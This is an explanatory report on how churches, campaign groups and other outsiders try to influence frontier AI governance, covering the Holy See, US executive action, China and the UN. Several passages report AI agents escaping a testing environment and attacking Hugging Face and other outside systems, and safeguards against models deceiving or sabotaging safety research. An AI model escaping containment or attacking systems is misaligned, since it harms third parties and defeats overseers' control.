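# The influence of religious bodies and civil society on the governance of frontier AI

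## What non-state influence on AI means and how to test for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build them, and a few governments set the rules those companies work under. Churches, campaign groups, professional bodies, unions, investors and the companies' own staff also want a say in what gets built, how fast and with what safeguards. These groups cannot pass laws or block a model's release, so they can only try to influence the people who can. How often they succeed is an open question.

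A non-state actor is an organisation or group that is not a government and tries to affect public decisions. AI companies technically meet this definition, but they make many of the decisions at issue, so they are better grouped with governments as targets of influence. Civil society is a narrower term for voluntary organisations that are neither part of government nor run for profit. It includes a charity that grades AI companies, but not an investment fund that presses the same companies at a shareholder meeting.

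Many of these bodies rely on moral authority, the ability to get others to heed one's judgement of right and wrong without the power to compel or pay them. Churches rely on it most openly, but campaign groups have some too. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) cite a 2003 survey in which Western Europeans rated non-governmental organisations (NGOs) as more trustworthy than private corporations. They also note that scholars describe NGOs as savvy interest groups, good at exploiting opportunities and scarce resources. This is a reason to check a campaign's claims of success as carefully as we would check a company's safety claims.

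Being trusted does not give non-state bodies a vote on AI governance. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out agreements, even though AI diplomacy involves many kinds of participant and the line between states and the rest can look blurred. Non-state bodies have more room in soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and statements of principle that no legislature has passed. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how non-profit and civil society organisations write some of these themselves. A published code has influence only once a company or a government does something in response.

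### The Holy See, a church with ambassadors

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is only partly a non-state actor because it also conducts foreign relations much as a state does. It has diplomatic relations with 184 states, the European Union and the Sovereign Military Order of Malta, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026).

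It has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), a resolution, sets out what that status allows. The Holy See may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers, and have its papers circulated as official documents without going through a member state. It may co-sponsor a draft resolution only where the draft refers to the Holy See itself. It may not vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates. The resolution followed an attempt to remove the Holy See as an observer, according to CNEWA, a Catholic aid agency, which also quotes a former Vatican envoy to the UN: "We have no vote because that is our choice." (There were exceptions elsewhere in the system. A United Nations note on the resolution mentions a right to vote in electing judges to the tribunals for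 the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.)

Unlike any campaign group, the Holy See has also joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some scholars take as a model for an international AI agency.

If the Vatican gets a sentence into a UN text, it does not follow that a Baptist convention or a council of imams could have done the same, because the Holy See has diplomatic privileges as well as moral authority. Leo XIV used moral authority, as any religious leader might, when he wrote an encyclical (a formal letter of teaching) on AI in 2026, but his diplomats use a privilege of statehood when they circulate a paper in the General Assembly. UN News' *Diplomacy of the conscience* shows the Holy See combining the two by using its observer seat to state its views on peace and human dignity.

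### Four kinds of pressure

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes four things that campaigners working across national borders do in their daily work, while other scholars have traced the stages by which norms spread over years or decades.

Campaigners gather information and get it to people who can act on it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for instance, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Such information can help campaigners gain access to policymaking. In international organisations, according to Tallberg (2018), officials control access to the policy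 process and need information, while NGOs have information and want access, so each supplies the other. Officials cannot screen the information perfectly and NGOs have reason to select what favours their cause, so some of the NGOs' preferences end up in the policy. The index calls for the same caution because one of its seven graders, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, though this does not make the grades wrong.

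Symbols use a story or gesture to make a remote problem vivid to outsiders, and they need not add new facts. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over AI's safety risks. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the resignation alongside a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The arguments were already familiar, but the resignation had force because the researcher gave up a job to make them.

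A group with little power of its own can also use someone else's, which Keck and Sikkink called leverage. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in a California court. They are seeking an injunction (a court order) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Public Citizen has no authority over these companies, but an injunction would legally bind them.

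The remaining kind of pressure holds the powerful to their own promises. It suits AI well because AI companies have published so many promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with an ability to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. The company also conceded that its wording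 was "ambiguous". The weakness of this approach is that a company can word its own promises loosely. In September, the same watchdog made an allegation that leaves less room for interpretation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

### How far influence can go

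These are all things that campaigners do, and none of them is yet a result. Results come in four grades:

- Attention: deciders, or the press and public they watch, take notice of a concern.
- Wording: a group's idea or phrase enters a text, such as a bill, a declaration or a company policy.
- A formal decision: someone with authority passes the law, signs the agreement, issues the order or adopts the policy.
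- Changed conduct: a company or government acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted. It delays a release, say, or runs a test it would have skipped.

The grades can occur in a different order. For example, a private warning might change conduct without any publicity. Still, most campaigns announce results at the top of the list, even though the safety of an AI system depends on those at the bottom.

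The AI Safety Index shows that public attention can grow while companies weaken specific safety commitments. The index has won wide press coverage over several editions, yet in the July 2026 edition the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Several companies did publish fuller safety frameworks over the same period, but this may not be due to the index, since legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, as the institute itself notes.

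Formal decisions can also go unimplemented. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that some 126 of the governments show a commitment to responsible AI. Where a framework was active, however, it found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. The index did not assess AI companies, so these figures don't apply directly to frontier developers, but they suggest a rough discount to apply when a campaign reports that a government has adopted its principles.

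### Tracing a decision to its cause

*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) defined influence as occurring when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters the behaviour of negotiators, and many later studies use this definition. Showing that behaviour was altered requires a comparison with what the negotiators would have done anyway. The definition is too narrow for AI because it covers only information, and a lawsuit or a resignation can alter behaviour as well. But it does distinguish influence from access, activity and resources, which Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain that studies of NGOs have often confused with it. A bishop who has met a chief executive has had access, and a group with forty staff and a large budget has resources, but neither fact shows that anybody decided anything differently.

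Political scientists usually address this problem with process tracing. The researcher takes a single decision, lists the possible explanations, and asks which best fits the evidence. The method relies mainly on four kinds of evidence, and a recent episode in California shows what each can and cannot settle.

Timing can rule out a supposed cause that came after the decision, but it can seldom show which of two earlier events was the cause. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". Advocacy groups had pressed for strong rules well before this, so their pressure could have caused the reversal. But so could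 an incident only weeks earlier, in July, when hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

Documents are better evidence of influence. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the SB 53 bill, lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, under the heading "source". Because it is an official record made at the time by people with no obvious reason to flatter the groups, it is good evidence that they contributed to the bill. It is weaker evidence about the final text, since the Assembly amended the bill in September 2025, and it does not show why the members voted as they did.

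Testimony from the people who made a decision deserves more weight than a campaigner's account, and still more when it reflects badly on the speaker. If a senator says she meant to vote no until an advocacy group's lawyer showed her a flaw in the company's case, she is admitting that she was wrong, which people do not often invent. Her thanks to the group would be weaker evidence, because she loses nothing by giving it.

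Most claims of influence fail when tested against rival explanations. *Formal Bayesian process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2015) requires a researcher to compare a hypothesis with clearly stated rivals, never with its bare negation. For OpenAI's request, "the campaign did not cause it" is too vague to predict any evidence, but "the Hugging Face attack caused it" does predict some. If the attack prompted the request, the request should focus on the kind of failure that occurred in July; if the campaigners prompted it, it should resemble what they had been asking for. The attack certainly influenced the state of California, which puts the July incident at the front of its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

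Rival explanations can also be true at the same time. Fairfield and Charman discuss a study of Latin American presidents who broke their campaign promises on economic policy, either to serve voters or to enrich themselves. They split those two motives into five hypotheses, three of which are mixtures. A mixture seems quite plausible for OpenAI as well. The attack may have made some change necessary, and the advocates may have had proposals ready. On the public record, the attack is the stronger explanation for when the company acted, and the advocates' influence on what it asked for remains unproven.

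### A worked example

The reasoning has a simple mathematical form, Bayes' theorem. It combines how likely a claim seemed before the evidence came in (the prior probability) with how much better the evidence fits that claim than its rival (the likelihood ratio):

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a church coalition campaigns for a company to delay a model, and the company delays it. Before looking closely, a researcher puts the probability that the campaign changed the decision at 30%. She gives the other 70% to the rival explanation, that engineers found a fault, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She then finds an internal memo, written before the decision, that discusses the coalition's argument. She judges that such a memo is four times as likely to exist if the campaign changed the decision as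 if it did not. Multiplying 0.43 by 4 gives odds of about 1.71, which is a probability of about 63%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If a campaign caused 30 of 100 delays like this one, and the memo turned up in 80% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70, it would appear in 24 cases with influence and 14 without. Of the 38 cases with a memo, 24, or 63%, would be real instances of influence.

So a fairly strong piece of evidence has moved the claim from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. A second piece of equal strength would raise the probability to about 87%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper articles based on the same press release, for example, count as one piece of evidence.

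The weakest part of this calculation is the likelihood ratio of four. A ratio of two would give 46%, and a ratio of ten would give 81%. Fairfield and Charman, who favour the method, admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They think the method is mainly useful for showing exactly where two scholars disagree and for training intuition. The 63% also doesn't measure how much of the outcome the campaign caused. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns that process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect.

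### Why praise and sequence prove little

By the same arithmetic, public praise is weak evidence of influence. Politicians praise campaigns that changed their minds, but also campaigns that already agreed with them and campaigns whose members vote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a minister would praise the coalition with 90% probability if it had influenced her and 80% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is barely above one, so her praise raises a 30% prior probability of influence to about 33%. It is also weak evidence when company executives welcome a religious leader's "important contribution". Such praise is easy for them to give, and they may even offer it instead of what the campaign asked for.

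A law passed after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it. Campaigners put money and staff into bills that already have a chance, so laws would tend to follow campaigns even if campaigning did nothing. The campaign and the law can also share a cause, such as a frightening incident that brings in both donations for the advocates and votes for the bill. To show that the campaign had an effect, a researcher needs evidence linking it to the decision, such as a clause that only the campaign had proposed or a legislator who switched sides after meeting with campaigners.

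Observers can also underestimate influence. Sikkink (2018), in *The Information Paradox*, argues that campaigners who succeed in creating an issue and documenting abuses can make advocacy look ineffective. For example, the more carefully the Future of Life Institute records broken pledges, the worse the industry looks, and the easier it is to conclude that scrutiny achieves nothing. Outsiders also don't see some successes, such as when a company quietly drops a risky release. And a company that gave way under pressure has good reason to present the change as its own idea, so if its decision-makers don't mention a campaign, that should only slightly lower the estimated probability that the campaign influenced them.

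## How a few governments and companies make the main decisions

The five decisions that most affect how risky frontier AI becomes are what to train, when to release it, who gets access, how much to spend on safety, and which countries may buy AI chips. In the United States, company executives make the first four, and the federal government makes the last.

| Decision | Who takes it in the US | Main legal limit |
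|---|---|---|
| What to train | Company executives | No federal licence requirement |
| When to release a model | Company executives | Voluntary federal review of up to 30 days |
| Who gets access | Company executives, with some federal say over early users | None at federal level |
| How much to spend on safety | Company executives and boards | State laws that make companies publish safety plans and follow them |
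| Which chips companies may export | The president and the Commerce Department | Export-control law, which Congress can change |

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Earlier that year, in April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June it had added another 150 organisations (Newsday, 2026). A private company was therefore choosing which banks and technology firms could be first to use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

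Safety spending is harder to see from outside because much of it is staff time and delayed launches. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings only after the attacks.

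The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence, but the president can make that decision himself. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced on social media that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

### An order cancelled and revived

At the start of 2026, Trump wanted as little AI regulation as possible, but Mythos unsettled some of his officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Officials drafted an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress, that would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 90 days before their release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives beside him.

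Trump cancelled the signing of the order hours beforehand. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI "czar", persuaded the White House to call it off. They found allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The industry was not united, as OpenAI supported the order.

A rival explanation is that Trump needed little persuading. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". The same source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a rude name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

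Within two weeks, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had revived the order with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told officials they could not put off an order forever. On 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on the order, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved it that night because he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, and he signed it the next day without a ceremony.

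Sacks and the companies had attacked the 90-day window, and it shrank to 30 days while most of the text survived. This is good evidence that they influenced the wording. It also suggests that Trump's dislike of regulation cannot fully explain the cancellation, since he signed much the same order once the industry found it acceptable. Officials, executives and Sacks appear in press accounts of the meetings, but no church, union or campaign group does. The jibe about doomers might mean that safety advocates' ideas had reached the drafters, but opponents might equally have used it because it was a convenient insult.

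Executive orders direct federal agencies, and Trump's AI safety order left companies free to refuse review of their new models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* quotes a clause under which the review scheme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later president can also revoke the order, as Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office.

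The order did give some officials discretion. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify for review, and agencies help pick the "trusted partners" who get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, called this a "dangerous precedent" in an interview that Newsday carried. He feared the government could use that discretion against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

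Outsiders will struggle to check how officials use this discretion, because the order made the process for choosing models classified. Officials discussed a testing framework in August but did not publish it. Without access to the criteria, a campaign group cannot argue that they are too weak or show that a company released a model that failed them.

### The accord of 29 September

By September, a run of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems had split the industry's leaders. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted leading companies to slow down, and that Musk and Altman wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had played down the danger.

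Zuckerberg and Huang nevertheless did most to shape what came next. Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and their conversation produced the idea of an industry pledge. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. This account comes from unnamed insiders, who may exaggerate their own side's role, but two news organisations reported it separately. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, notes that Politico relied on five people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped with the text.

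*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names 31 people who had accepted the invitation. They are cabinet members, White House staff, technology executives and investors. None represents a church, union, campaign group or university. Altman was at OpenAI's annual conference, so the company's president, Greg Brockman, went in his place.

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The signatories each promised internal controls on their models, internal and external auditors to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some were already doing part of this or had promised to.

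The accord had no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", an unusual reliance on moral authority given that his government could ask Congress to regulate the companies. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expected the companies to enforce it by "policing each other". Rivals have the expertise to spot one another's failures, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation, and a company that exposes a competitor risks being exposed in return.

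The accord could still gain legal force in two ways. First, Congress could write it into law. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, but Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes legislation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Second, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceiving customers, can treat a broken public promise as a deception, so a company that advertised its compliance and then skipped the audit would take a legal risk.

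Trump posted the text late that evening, after the signing, so outside experts could comment only once it was final. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust.

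### What became of the promised committee

Trump said at the time that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he instead named four officials to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force": Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair; Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). All six work for the administration, and the companies' promises are part of the president's own policy, so the task force is hardly an independent judge of those promises.

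The Super Intelligence Force also lacks the power to compel anyone. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Ferguson has more power over the companies in his other job at the FTC, where he has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The inclusion of a non-profit matters to any outside group that hopes to help test models, because the work may bring legal exposure as well as access.

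The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what they called "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, citing Bloomberg). Michael took on building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and Clayton and Cairncross took charge of the accord.

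On 3 December the task force's leaders met the six signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January.

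These are still voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later. Even so, the dates make it easier to embarrass companies into keeping the accord, because on 1 January a watchdog can ask each of six companies to name its auditor. In October it could only complain that the promises were vague.

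### How China decides

In China, the Communist Party's Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders, sets the priorities, and government bodies turn them into rules. Party commissions on cyberspace and on science and technology coordinate the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of the party's cyberspace commission, leads rulemaking for public AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and its technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, steers investment in computing.

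Chinese developers must meet government requirements before release that American developers do not face. Interim measures issued in July 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion. The measures cover political content as well as safety, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt models not offered to the public in China, so companies still have considerable choice about what to train.

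Companies and scholars can affect the details. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the measures in April 2023, invited comments, and then softened several provisions. The draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve it. Some founders also have direct access to the leadership. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025.

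Independent groups have very little ability to influence AI policy in China. A Chinese association generally has to register with the state and often needs a sponsoring official body. Since 2017, a foreign NGO that wants an office in mainland China has also needed a sponsor and has had to register with the police. Legal religious activity takes place through state-supervised associations, and the Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing. A group that campaigned publicly against a Communist Party priority, as American groups campaign against fast AI development, could lose its legal status or face harsher punishment. Outsiders can therefore influence policy most easily by giving expert advice quietly through Chinese scientists whom officials already consult.

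China and the United States have begun to deal with each other on AI, but only narrowly. Talks were on hold in the spring while the Trump administration settled its domestic policy, and WIRED reported that the June order freed Bessent to explore a shared framework for advanced systems. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could keep one country from mistaking a rogue AI agent's attack for a deliberate one, but it does not limit what either country builds. Trump sounded unwilling to go much further. "Because we're leading," he told reporters a week later, "Why would I want to do anything?"

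### Do only a handful of people decide?

Much of the American record supports this claim. Three men with access to the White House helped stop an order, and one of them drafted the accord that the industry signed four months later. But the people in this small circle disagree. OpenAI backed the May order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and in June Wiles and Bessent got an order approved despite Sacks's resistance. Outsiders without direct access may still find an ally in the circle who wants evidence or public backing.

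The European Union can also constrain the companies, and it has firmer legal authority over frontier developers than the White House has sought. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the European market. These rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe. A developer could avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market. It is doubtful how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

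US states bind the same companies with laws such as SB 53. Courts can bind them too, and the companies warn investors about this. Duball quotes Anthropic's share prospectus on the risk of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But judges mostly act after someone has been harmed, so how much they can improve safety beforehand depends on how much companies fear being sued.

Chip suppliers could slow the entire AI industry. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. But these suppliers add only a few companies to the group that makes the main decisions, and they earn more when AI developers build faster. Huang, who sat next to Trump at the September lunch, has used his influence to counter alarm about AI.

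Large customers also have leverage, since a bank or a government department can write safety terms into a contract or switch to a rival. Customers have less leverage when only one company sells the model they need, as Mythos's early users may have found. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other companies' models as well as their own, were independent enough to decline the accord, but their refusal did not get the signatories to accept stricter terms.

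Local opposition to data centres is a more surprising constraint. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said on 29 September that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, to calm bipartisan opposition where they build. This is only a promise, and it concerns money and electricity rather than the safety of models. Still, scattered residents won a concession without being at the meeting. They had this influence because companies need land, power and often local permits, which a president cannot easily supply.

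The claim that a few governments and companies make the main decisions is largely right about who can start frontier AI projects. In the United States, a few executives can train and release a frontier model without asking anyone's permission, and a few officials decide whether to ask more of them. But regulators, courts, customers and towns can penalize or obstruct the companies, though often only after a company has trained the model, and sometimes after the model has done damage.

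### Where outsiders can enter

Religious bodies and campaigners have a formal opening in Washington through the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes coordinating the government's dealings with companies, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Stan. A meeting with the task force would give them only access, but its members have until mid-February to settle their approach, and advice usually counts for more before officials commit themselves. The science advisers' report offers another opening. Federal law generally requires advisory committees of this kind to hold open meetings and accept written statements, and safety groups already work on issues close to "model control and accountability".

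The accord's deadlines give technical groups a reason to act now. Few details of the audits are public, so a group that published a credible minimum standard in December could give journalists, investors and board members a way to judge the companies' own standards in January. Some non-profits could also offer to carry out the audits. They would see far more than the public does, but they would rely on money from the companies they were judging. Such dependence is the usual route to capture, in which a body meant to restrain an industry comes to serve it.

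Campaigners can also try to persuade President Trump's supporters. Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that much of Trump's political movement favours regulating AI. Churches may reach these voters more easily than safety organisations can, since many already belong to congregations and few would trust a group that the White House calls doomers.

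At the state and local level in the United States, residents can object when a company applies to build a data centre, and voters can press state legislators. In the European Union, a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk, which gives researchers with evidence of danger a route to a regulator that can act on it. Governments can also raise AI at the United Nations, where non-state bodies can lobby the delegates.

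## What the United Nations and other multilateral bodies can and cannot do

A multilateral body is an organisation or process in which many states negotiate and decide together. The United Nations, with 193 member states, is the largest. Smaller ones include the G7, the Council of Europe and the AI summits that began in 2023. These bodies can gather evidence, agree on wording and embarrass a government that stays out, but none of them can order OpenAI to delay a model or make the United States admit an inspector.

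### How a UN text comes about

Most UN texts on AI are resolutions of the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. A group of states proposes a draft, or the Assembly's president asks two ambassadors to lead the drafting. Delegations request changes, and the drafters revise the text until no delegation objects strongly enough to demand a vote. If one demands a vote, a simple majority is normally enough to adopt the resolution.

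In September 2024, world leaders agreed to set up the UN's two main bodies on AI as part of a digital policy agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led several months of negotiations in New York over the details. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* traces these negotiations up to 26 August 2025, when Resolution 79/325, which created the bodies, was adopted without any state asking for a vote.

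Delegations narrowed the text over successive drafts. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the opening paragraph used "non-military" only to describe the compact. In the third draft, the resolution itself did "not touch" military AI. The fourth draft extended the exclusion to everything the new bodies would do, and the Assembly kept that wording. As a result, the UN's scientists are not allowed to study autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse of AI where it concerns the military.

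Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can decide the organisation's internal affairs, such as its budget and committees, but can only make recommendations to states. A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The Security Council can bind every member when it finds a threat to international peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the UN cannot bind the governments that matter most for frontier AI unless they agree.

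### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, bars UN employees and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel assesses existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. It cannot demand data from companies, so it depends largely on what developers choose to publish about matters such as how they test unreleased models.

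The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the members from an open call, and the Assembly approved his list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

The United States had asked for the vote on the scientific panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American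 allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Two Americans sit on the panel anyway, because members don't represent their governments.

Countries disagreed from the start about how independent the panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Funding could also become a problem, because the resolution gave the panel no new UN funds and encouraged states and companies to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. After the panel published its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not explained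 how it secures its independence.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first report, came out on 1 July 2026. The panel's co-chairs were the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may get it too late. It puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure their own effects.

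The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The report comes close to a recommendation once, when it calls a UN-based forum for AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss AI policy. It cannot adopt rules. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States took part only at working level. An adviser from the White House science office spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

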